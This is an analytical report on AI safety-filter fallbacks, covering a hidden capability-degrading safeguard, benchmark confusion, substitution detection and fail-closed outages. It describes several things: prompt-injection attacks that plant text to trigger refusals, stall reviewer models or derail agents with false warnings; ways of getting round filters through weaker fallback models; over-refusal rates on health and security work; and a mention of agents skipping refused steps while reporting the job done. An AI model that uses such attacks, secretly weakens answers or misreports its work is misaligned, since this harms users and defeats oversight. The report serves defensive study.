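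The condition is easiest to break when somebody other than the provider chooses the second model. Anthropic's list of permitted targets applies to fallbacks inside its API. But a developer can also catch the refusal in her own software, or in a gateway such as LiteLLM, and send the request to any model she likes. That model might be as capable as the one that refused and have hardly any filters. Nobody then checks the three conditions unless the developer does.

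Weaker capability also offers no protection against an outsider who hijacks someone else's assistant with planted text, which can itself trigger the switch. Opus 5 may lack the rare skill needed to make a biological weapon, but forwarding a private file to a stranger takes no such skill. This attacker cares only about which model is easier to trick, and a provider can't determine that from the first model's dangerous knowledge. The fallback model needs to resist planted instructions about as well as the primary does, and its provider has to measure that resistance separately.

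### What carries over from the first model?

When a classifier stops Fable partway through an answer, the partial text is kept only if the answer was being streamed. Otherwise, neither the user nor Opus sees what Fable wrote, so the condition holds for that answer.

The safety argument doesn't fully hold with streaming, because the user has already read part of Fable's answer and Opus continues from it. Fable might have produced the difficult part, such as the overall plan, before the classifier triggered, leaving Opus with steps it could complete. Together, they could produce an answer that Opus could not have produced alone.

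Bricken and colleagues describe a related exception for developers who handle the retry themselves. If a model refuses partway through an answer, Anthropic lets these developers give Opus 4.8 the unfinished answer as the start of its own reply. Requests to Opus 4.8 normally can't do this. One likely reason is that a model may finish a harmful answer that it would have refused to begin. The availability argument fails here because the fallback permits something that a direct request to Opus 4.8 does not.

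Three things limit the damage. The API passes on only the visible text of the fragment, not Fable's internal reasoning, which might be more useful to an attacker. Opus's classifiers check the fragment along with the rest of the conversation. And if Fable's classifier works quickly, it stops the answer near the point where the harmful content begins.

A provider could run a simple experiment to measure how much an attacker gains in practice. It would give its fallback model the same harmful tasks twice, once from the beginning and once from the point where the classifier stopped the stronger model. If the fallback model did clearly better when it continued the stronger model's answer, streamed answers should start over like the others, even though the user would then see a reply break off and begin again.

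Opus can also read all of Fable's visible answers from earlier in the conversation, which may include an hour of unflagged work before one message triggers the filter. In a session with several agents, only the refused agent moves to the fallback model, according to Bricken and colleagues, while the others stay on Fable. A harmful project could therefore consist mostly of Fable's work, with Opus filling in the parts that Fable's filter blocked.

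A user could do the same thing by copying text between two windows, so the fallback adds convenience more than ability. But because users can combine answers from both models, the capability condition can't be judged one request at a time. The relevant comparison is between what someone can achieve with Opus alone and what they can achieve with Opus plus every answer that Fable's filters allow.

### What happens as fallback models improve?

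When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this affected under 5% of sessions on average. By 7 August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology, and Anthropic had narrowed the biology filter, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. These changes helped legitimate users but also loosened the system, because Fable passed on fewer biology questions and the ones it did pass on went to a better model than before.

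For cybersecurity, Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Opus 5 was evidently too capable for that role, since its own cyber filters send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 then proved too capable in biology as well, and Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's, with Opus 5 as the fallback. Anthropic hasn't published a rule, but the pattern suggests that requests on each subject go to the newest Opus model that doesn't itself need a fallback on that subject.

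A simpler rule, such as "use the newest Opus", would have failed within months. Anthropic's scores for Fable 5.2 and its rivals include Opus 5.5 with its safeguards removed, alongside Mythos 5.1. As Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has the cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Opus 5.5 scored higher than Mythos 5.1 on all three of the relevant tests:

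| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cyber operations in several stages) | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| Rediscovering known software vulnerabilities | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% |

If Anthropic had sent Fable 5.1's refused requests to Opus 5.5, they would have reached a model at least as good at these tasks as Fable 5.1, and only Opus 5.5's own filters could have blocked them. A model's name or price tier is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a safe fallback, and the capability condition must be tested again whenever either model changes.

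The standard for judging a fallback can also drift. After the Amazon case, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks partly by "capability gain", meaning how far they take a user beyond widely available tools, including weaker AI models. If fallbacks were scored the same way, which seems natural, and public models kept improving, a fallback model could become more dangerous every year and still score low, because something equally dangerous would be available elsewhere. Comparing a fallback with the alternatives shows only how much danger using it adds, so deciding whether its help has become too dangerous requires a fixed threshold, set by what an attacker could do with that help.

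Keeping the same fallback model also has a drawback. The gap between Fable and Opus 4.8 grows with each release, so a security professional whose legitimate request trips the filter falls further behind. Eventually Anthropic will want to retire Opus 4.8. It will then have to send flagged cybersecurity requests to another model weak enough to answer them safely, send them to a newer model whose filters provide the protection that weakness provides now, or refuse them.

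## Should users be told when a weaker mode has answered?

When Anthropic's apps pass a refused request to Opus, the user sees a notice. But for about two days in June 2026, one of Fable 5's safeguards weakened the model's answers without users being told.

### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's apps showed users the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 when it was triggered by cybersecurity, biology or suspected distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers to train its own.

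Another safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced the card's original text. Fable would not switch to another model, and the user would not see the intervention. Fable would still answer, but less effectively, through methods such as these:

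- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction.
- **Steering vectors** are sets of numbers that software adds to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights and leaving the rest alone.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break those terms, who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections.

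Criticism began within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected reactions for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would help those who say AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while holding others back. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease would get worse help.

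Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, thought Anthropic was entitled to use its visible filters. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he asked why requests about AI research didn't get the same kind of classifier. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned AI".

Anthropic backed down within two days. It told WIRED and Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and apologised. In a fuller statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. On 11 June, Anthropic rewrote the system card to match.

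Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

Anthropic disclosed the restriction but not when it was applied. Fable itself wrote the weakened answers, so even a log that named the answering model would have looked normal. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* incorrectly reported that Anthropic had not documented the restriction and that Fable quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model.

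### The case for hiding it

Anthropic said in its statement that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. The company said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

thezvi fills in the reasoning. A visible switch gives an attacker an "oracle": he sends a request, sees whether it trips the classifier, rewords it and tries again. To keep small changes of wording from getting through, the provider has to widen the filter, which then catches more innocent requests. If the provider hides the switch, the attacker has to infer it from the quality of the answers, which varies anyway. More innocent users therefore get the full model. Anthropic told Fortune that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

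In an AI service, the notice may go to the person the safeguard is meant to stop. Warnings in network security don't have this problem. The TLS fallback signal goes to a server whose operator wants to avoid weak connections, and the attacker learns little from the alert because he caused the failed handshake himself.

It is unclear how much secrecy would have helped. According to thezvi, Anthropic said its main targets were foreign adversaries, for whom a banned account is a minor obstacle. A well-funded laboratory could run the code that Fable wrote, measure how well it trained a model, and compare the result with its own engineers' work. This is slower than reading a notice, but such a laboratory has the resources to do it. The low false-positive rate was also Anthropic's own estimate, and users could hardly dispute it if they couldn't tell when the safeguard had acted.

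thezvi also points out that every AI company holds its models back in ways that users can't see, mostly through training. Those limits are at least part of the model that everyone tests and uses. A safeguard that acts only on certain requests can make a model perform well in a public test and badly at a particular customer's work.

### The case for telling users

A user who knows that a filter flagged her request by mistake can reword it, complain or use another tool. Without a notice, she may spend days looking for her own error in code that the provider deliberately made worse.

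Hidden safeguards can also affect users whose queries are never weakened, because those users may worry that they have been. thezvi argues that if 0.03% of queries are weakened but people worry about 3% of them, the worry does more damage than the safeguard. thezvi also argues that a visible switch to Opus for 0.3% of queries would be less disruptive, even though it would affect ten times as many. The percentages are illustrative and nobody has measured the worry, but Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field.

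Notices also help a provider find its own errors. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. The version it launched did not increase the signs of distress seen in those prototypes, but this is little evidence of whether it weakened the answers it was meant to weaken. Users could have reported mistakes only if they knew the safeguard had acted. Anthropic's earlier routing faults took weeks to diagnose partly because users could report only that answers had got worse.

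Secrecy could also make planted text more harmful. If an outsider planted text in a developer's project that triggered a hidden safeguard, her assistant would do worse work without her knowing why. A visible switch to another model would give her a reason to look for the cause.

The strongest argument for secrecy is about what triggers a safeguard, but users mainly need to know that it has acted. A provider can tell them that a weaker model answered without revealing which words triggered the filter. An attacker would still learn whether each attempt had triggered it, so withholding those details reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. thezvi suggests removing offenders from Fable, banning their accounts or admitting only approved users. Anthropic could do any of these openly, without giving customers deliberately poor answers.

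### What were evaluators measuring?

Even visible fallbacks complicate testing, because a score for "Fable 5" may include work by Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so outside testers who used it had to search the logs to find out which model had done what.

Vals AI, which runs tests of useful work, published two sets of scores for Fable. When it let Opus answer the questions Fable refused, Fable scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and ranked second. When it counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of those tasks triggered a filter.

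Both approaches are valid, since developers will get about the higher score with the fallback on and the lower one with it off. Neither score isolates Fable's ability. To measure that, testers need to separate Fable's answers from Opus's. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, Fable's filters intervened in about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those where Opus did some or all of the work. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between the models.

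Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming benchmark, 20.9% of Fable's trials fell back to Opus 4.8 for the rest of the task. Fable scored 84.3%. Mythos 5, which is the same model without those safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since added this record-keeping to Inspect, its software for running evaluations. AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect records which model was requested, which model produced each answer, and how many fallbacks occurred in each test item. These records include later requests that sticky routing sent straight to the fallback model. A refusal without a fallback typically scores zero, just as a failed attempt does, so Inspect also has a setting that reports refusals as errors. The safeguard on frontier model development now has its own named refusal category.

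Inspect could not have revealed the hidden version in this way, because no other model took over. The safeguard could have weakened the answers given to evaluators who test whether a model can speed up AI research, which would have made Fable seem less capable, and so less dangerous, than it was. Anthropic could have exempted these evaluators, but they would have had to trust that it had done so.

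### Can users detect a switch for themselves?

Researchers have developed tests for model substitution, in which a service sells access to one model and answers with another. They are mostly concerned with services that do this to cut costs, but the same tests might also detect an undisclosed fallback.

Some API providers do seem to substitute weaker models for the ones they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They checked 24 model endpoints at three resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, which is evidence of substitution but not proof. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), an audit of ten commercial gateways, also found downgraded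 models.

The tests use different clues:

- **Model equality testing** compares a batch of answers with a batch from the genuine model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested how well it copes when a provider switches only some requests.
- **LLMmap**, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used on the resellers, asks chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models.
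- **IRIS** asks for random numbers or strings, because models have different biases when they try to be random. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) describe it in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*
- **API-TAIL** runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. As Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *API-TAIL*, it adjusts for ordinary differences in settings, which affect the whole batch, and then counts the answers that remain unusual.

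| Test | Requests switched | Chance of detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 100% | 81% | 4.7% |
| Model equality testing, compressed copy | 20% | About 5% | 5% |
| LLMmap | 100% | 95% | 3% |
| IRIS, 80 requests | 30% | 85% on average | 1.7% |
| API-TAIL, 200 requests | 10% | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% |

The substitute models differed between tests, so the table doesn't show which test is best. The IRIS result also leaves out 54 of the 272 model pairs because the models in them were too hard to tell apart. Many of those pairs were closely related models.

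Models closely related to the claimed one are hard to detect, which is a serious gap because a provider's fallback is often an older or smaller model from the same family. In one setting, API-TAIL had at most a 7% chance of detecting the previous release of the claimed model, even when that release wrote a quarter of the answers. Compressed copies, which store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, are also hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the copies' text from the originals', and the classifiers did no better than guessing.

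An identity test can also pass the right model when it performs badly. At two of the resellers, LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash as genuine and a close match to the official version, but its accuracy on a medical exam was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's official API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could not establish why. IRIS deliberately ignores changes in reasoning effort, and it would probably have had trouble detecting Anthropic's hidden safeguard, which weakened Fable without replacing it.

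The tests need a genuine reference to compare against. API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights, which Anthropic doesn't publish for Fable. IRIS needs an endpoint that the tester trusts to serve the real model. A customer can check a reseller against the developer's own API, but she has no such reference if she suspects the developer.

Rare switches require many requests. Suppose a provider switches a random share ε of requests, and a switched answer gives itself away with probability q. Zhang, Zhang and Qin show that the number of requests needed to see at least one such answer, with a probability δ of missing them all, is about

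ln(1/δ) / (εq).

For a safeguard that affects 0.03% of requests, even a perfect test (q = 1) would need about 10,000 random requests to have a 95% chance of detecting it at least once.

Safety fallbacks, however, depend on what the user asks rather than occurring at random. A request for random digits would never trigger a safeguard aimed at people who train language models, however often a tester sent it. The tester would have to ask about the restricted subject and have a way of recognising a weakened answer. A dishonest provider can exploit the same weakness. Cai and colleagues describe how it could recognise known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

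Some checks use more than the text of the answer. Log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word fragment, can reveal small changes to a model. But a tester needs a reference copy of the model, and the provider has to supply the log-probabilities, which Anthropic did not do as of March 2025. Special hardware can instead prove which software and weights a server is running. In a trial with a small model and 64 simultaneous requests, Cai and colleagues found that using this hardware reduced the server's output by less than 3%. The provider has to install the hardware and give outsiders a way to check the server's software and weights.

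## What harm can failing closed do?

When a filter fails closed during an outage, the system blocks users' harmless requests along with harmful ones. False positives from a working filter cause the same kind of harm on a smaller scale, and they are easier to measure than outages.

### Health questions that set off a biology filter

*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested how often Claude Fable 5 passed ordinary health questions to its fallback model, Opus 4.8. The team used HealthSearchQA, a public collection of 3,173 questions like those people type into search engines. Fable 5 was available for only four days in June 2026 before Anthropic suspended it, and the team had to enter every question by hand, so they used the first 500 in alphabetical order. They entered each question in a new chat with default settings. Two reviewers separately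 recorded whether a notice of the switch appeared before any answer, and they agreed on 474 of the 500.

Fable 5 switched to its fallback on 243 questions (48.6%), answered 236 in full, and began answering the other 21 before a safety filter cut it off. Adiniaev and colleagues consider these interruptions medically more worrying than the switches, because the reader gets part of an answer without the qualifications that usually follow.

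The rate varied widely by medical field and question type. The table lists the three fields with the highest rates and the three with the lowest, then the question types.

| Group | Questions | Passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 36 | 88.9% |
| Reproduction and pregnancy | 29 | 79.3% |
| Infectious disease | 50 | 68% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 19 | 31.6% |
| Ear, nose, throat and eyes | 33 | 27.3% |
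| Mental and behavioural health | 19 | 26.3% |
| *Type:* prognosis or severity | 160 | 63.1% |
| *Type:* definition | 276 | 49.6% |
| *Type:* diagnosis or treatment | 55 | 1.8% |

Some fields have too few questions for their exact order to mean much. The alphabetical sample also had a larger share of prognosis questions than the full collection, but reweighting it to match barely changed the overall rate.

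Fable 5 almost always switched to its fallback when a question contained certain words. It switched on all ten questions with "spread", 21 of the 22 with "survive" and 27 of the 30 with "cancer". It also switched when asked whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips, but answered the same question about high blood pressure. The filter may have been reacting to biology vocabulary, which overlaps with medical vocabulary. This can't be confirmed from the study, because questions about treatment rarely name a disease and so differ from the others in both wording and content. The team also asked each question only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

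For comparison, the team put the same 500 questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 95 of them (19%). Only 25 of those were among the 243 that Fable 5 had handed to another model, fewer than the about 46 expected if the two systems had picked questions independently. The systems treated mostly different health questions as risky. Their rates aren't directly comparable, since Gemini refused outright rather than handing questions off.

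That difference also matters for judging the harm. The team didn't record what Opus 4.8 replied, and many users may have received a good answer from it. Nobody checked that each question was harmless, though a question about surviving ovarian cancer is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions doesn't contradict the study, because it covers every use of the model, including programming and office work.

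Anthropic expected many false positives when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, but refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Over the summer it rewrote the filter's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and retrained the filter on new examples. The August update was meant to let through everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, and it cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. If the cut applied evenly to the 500 questions, about 7% would still trigger a fallback. Anthropic acknowledges that the remaining fallbacks on dual-use questions make Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research.

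### Security work that looks like an attack

People who defend computers have a similar problem because they need to discuss the techniques attackers use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

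The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system, which means closing its weaknesses before someone exploits them, and 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software. They refused no requests about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

Models refused students who mentioned having permission 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for other students. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. When the team removed the claims from refused prompts, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, since a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

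All three models date from 2024, and the team counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. The imbalance between attackers and defenders is more likely to last, because an attacker can choose a model with no such limits, while a company's security team usually has to use the one its employer approved. A student can reword a refused question, but an automated defender may skip a refused step and report that the job is done.

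### How someone can trigger the block on purpose

An attacker who knows that a filter overreacts can use it against other people. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that the filters on Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memories and content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a fallback.

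Such a trigger could be hard to remove. If the user switches back to the stronger model, the filter may trip again as long as the offending text remains in the conversation. Anthropic recommends editing the previous message, which helps if the user wrote the text but not if it is somewhere in a long document. The victim may also have to pay for some of the refusals.

Research on deliberate false positives goes back at least to *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024). The researchers generated harmless-looking strings, around 30 characters long, that made the filter Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of legitimate requests. The attacker had to know the filter's internal workings, which was possible because Meta publishes the filter, and had to insert the string into the victim's requests, for instance by tampering with a saved prompt template. Someone with that much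 access could do plenty of other damage, but repeated refusals may not prompt anyone to search for an intruder because they look like the result of a strict filter. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned a ChatGPT model on 20 poisoned examples, after which it refused 78% of requests.

Attackers can reach agents more easily, because agents read outside material as part of their work. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false warnings, such as a notice of an urgent compliance hold, in documents and notes that agents had to read. The underlying records showed no such hold, so the right response was to check them and carry on. Each agent attempted 51 tasks with and without the warning, first under ordinary instructions and then with an added instruction to put caution first. The table gives the share of tasks that an agent completed without the warning but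 failed with it.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

Gemini was the hardest model to fool with a false warning under ordinary instructions, but the easiest under cautious ones. Without a false warning, it succeeded on 96% of tasks under both sets of instructions, so an operator who tested only those tasks would have seen no harm from the extra caution. The result for GPT-5.4 is less clear, because the cautious instructions also reduced its success rate on tasks with no warning, from 88% to 71%.

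Xiao also found signs that agents respond to alarming language more than to risk. In seven tasks involving documents under a real legal hold, DeepSeek stopped every time the text phrased the hold as a warning, but never when the text stated the same restriction as plain facts. The effect was weaker in the other two models and disappeared for DeepSeek in a second set of tasks. An agent that shows this effect can be vulnerable to false alarms and still miss a real restriction.

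An instruction to check warnings against official records raised completion rates on 15 document tasks with false warnings to 73–100%, from 13–33% under the cautious instruction. In these tests, Xiao labelled each source as trustworthy or not, but a real service would have to determine this itself.

### Stalling the reviewer

An attacker can also keep a check from reaching a verdict. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model reviewers that reason about each action before allowing it. Planted text can imitate the structure of a safety analysis, so the reviewer treats it as more work and keeps reasoning. Texts developed on one freely available reviewer also worked on eight other models, which produced 13 to 63 times as much output as usual. Six older methods, which mostly tried to distract the model with unrelated puzzles, increased output by at most 20%.

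In tests on complete agent systems, the longest delays ranged from 18 times the normal review time for an agent that operated a desktop computer to 148 times for a group of cooperating agents. The group shared one reviewer, so a single planted document held up agents that had never read it.

A time limit ends the wait, but the operator must then choose whether to fail open, which helps an attacker who wants an unchecked action, or fail closed, which helps one who wants to stop the work. Repeated timeouts could also trip a circuit breaker like cdot65's and suspend scanning for everyone. A more capable reviewer doesn't necessarily help, because Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models could reason for even longer, as they followed the planted structure more faithfully. Claude Code removes tool results from its review requests, which should make this attack harder because much of the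 planted text would never reach the reviewer.

### Suspending a whole organisation

A suspension does more damage than a refusal, because it stops future requests as well as the current one. OpenAI's suspensions of access to its specialist security models last seven days unless the customer persuades support staff to lift them sooner. If the customer has identified its users separately, OpenAI may suspend only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the suspension can cover the whole organisation.

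One user could therefore cause everyone else to lose access, either by misusing the model or by doing legitimate work that resembles misuse. An outsider might do the same by planting text that makes a company's agent send suspicious requests. OpenAI reports no such attack, and its approval process keeps out most strangers. But the customers are security teams, and an attacker already inside a company's network would benefit if the company's defenders lost a tool for a week. OpenAI expects its checks to affect only a small part of traffic and acknowledges that they may sometimes flag legitimate security work.

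### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Two large outages in 2025 began in components that checked requests. Neither involved an attacker or an AI safety filter, but both took down AI services.

Google Cloud runs incoming requests through a program called Service Control, which checks that the sender is authorised and within their quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's copy of Google's incident report, explains how it failed. In May, Google added a quota check to the program. The new code had a fault that appeared only when a policy had blank fields, and nobody noticed it because no such policy existed during the gradual rollout. On 12 June someone added one. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began to crash and restart repeatedly in every region.

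Requests that needed its approval then returned errors. The code had no error handling for this case, so it failed closed without Google having chosen that policy, much like the filters in tianpan.co's examples whose policy nobody decided.

Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes. Recovery in one of the largest regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes, because so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. The outage also disabled Google's incident page, so the first public notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the companies affected included OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare.

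Google promised to rebuild Service Control to fail open, so that it keeps serving requests when one check breaks. That is easy to defend for quota checks, where at worst some customers exceed their limits for a while, but it would be much harder to defend for authorisation checks.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites and filters out attacks. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports that the disruption lasted about five and a half hours.

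The fault lay in a Cloudflare product that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The scoring model relies on a file of "features", the traits it looks for, which Cloudflare rebuilds every few minutes. A change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The file normally held about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200 set by the software that read it.

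Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the program that receives requests and passes them on, to a new one. The two versions handled the oversized file differently:

- The new proxy crashed when it tried to load the file and returned errors for all traffic that depended on the bot product.
- The old proxy kept running but couldn't calculate scores, so it gave every request a score of zero.

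The new proxy had failed closed. The old one is harder to classify because each customer's rules determined whether it failed open or closed. Its default score was zero, which marks a visitor as a bot, so customers whose rules blocked bots turned away large numbers of real visitors, while customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. If the default had been a score that meant "human", the same rules would have let every bot in.

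Many customers couldn't correct this themselves, because most who weren't already logged in couldn't reach the page where they manage their settings. Cloudflare's login page relies on Turnstile, a check that the visitor is human, and Turnstile had failed too. Access, Cloudflare's product for controlling who can log in to a company's internal applications, also failed closed, so nobody got through while its authentication was failing. Cloudflare's email filter lost one source of information and caught spam less accurately, but mail still arrived.

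The outage also resembled an attack. For a while the system alternated between producing good and bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page went down at the same time for an unrelated reason. Engineers first suspected a flood of hostile traffic. At 13:05, about an hour and a half after the trouble began, they moved Access and an internal storage service to an older version of the proxy because that version did less damage when it failed. They then replaced the bad file with an earlier copy, and traffic was mostly flowing again by 14:30.

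Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes another outage on 5 December, which stopped traffic for 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

A fallback to a human reviewer can also fail under load, as Waymo's did on 20 December 2025, during a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo programs its driverless cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In uncertain cases, a car sometimes sends a remote worker a confirmation request before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

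That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections. But so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in already congested streets. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area and directed the cars to pull over.

Stopping is the safe choice for one confused car on a quiet street, but much less safe when many cars do it during an emergency. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA, the city's transport authority, wrote in its summary of a later hearing that the surge also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency services use to reach the company. City dispatchers trying to get the cars moved called it 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San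 Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A team of remote workers that is large enough for ordinary days, when cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons, can be far too small when one event leaves many cars needing help at once. AI agents that hand decisions to a person have the same weakness, because one outage of an automatic reviewer could send every user's pending actions to people at the same time.

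At a hearing in March, San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned whether the city should depend on operators in the Philippines during an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, replied that the operators' location had made no difference and that the company can add remote staff as demand rises, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo also reduced that demand. Jain said the company can now notify its cars of a regional outage so that they cross dark intersections without asking anyone, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

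### When people switch the check off

Waymo responded by dropping a safety check in the conditions where it had caused trouble. That may well be right, given how many dark intersections the cars handled without incident. But it illustrates an indirect risk of failing closed. When a check blocks too much, people come under pressure to weaken it, and they may remove more protection than they need to.

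The clearest evidence comes from Cloudflare's bot detection. IsDown's *Bot Management Issues* (2026), a copy of Cloudflare's notice, says that in February 2026 the company turned off one of its detection methods because of false positives and warned customers that it might identify less automated traffic as a result. The method was still off two days later. Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026) describes a similar case in May, when the company disabled two other detections after problems that had affected some customers since before April, then brought them back gradually. By then Cloudflare had redesigned the bot product to fall back to its last working file and, if that file is missing, to fail open.

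The engineers who made these decisions knew what they were giving up and told their customers. Individual users may be less careful. Trębacz and colleagues warned that people who face constant approval prompts may switch their coding agent to an unrestricted mode. A security team that keeps meeting refusals could likewise move its work to a model with fewer safeguards, but neither Campbell and colleagues nor Adiniaev and colleagues studied what refused users did next. The risk is therefore plausible for AI filters but largely unmeasured.

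Anthropic lets security professionals and life science organisations apply for verified access, which relaxes some of its filters, though the security programme doesn't yet include Opus 5.5. Everyone else can edit a blocked message and try again, as the company suggests. This helps people who tripped the filter by accident, but honest users then reword and resend blocked requests much as attackers do, which probably makes attackers harder to spot.

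An attacker could also exploit the pressure to weaken a check, for example by trying to make a bot detection misfire on real visitors until their complaints persuaded the operator to turn it off. Neither of Cloudflare's notices mentions an attack, but in February ordinary false positives were enough to get a detection switched off.

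## When should a safety layer fail open, and when closed?

After their 2025 outages, Google and Cloudflare decided that the checks that had failed should fail open in future. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly make their coding agents' reviewers fail closed. These choices are compatible because a stalled website is a different kind of loss from a database deleted by an agent.

### The case for failing closed

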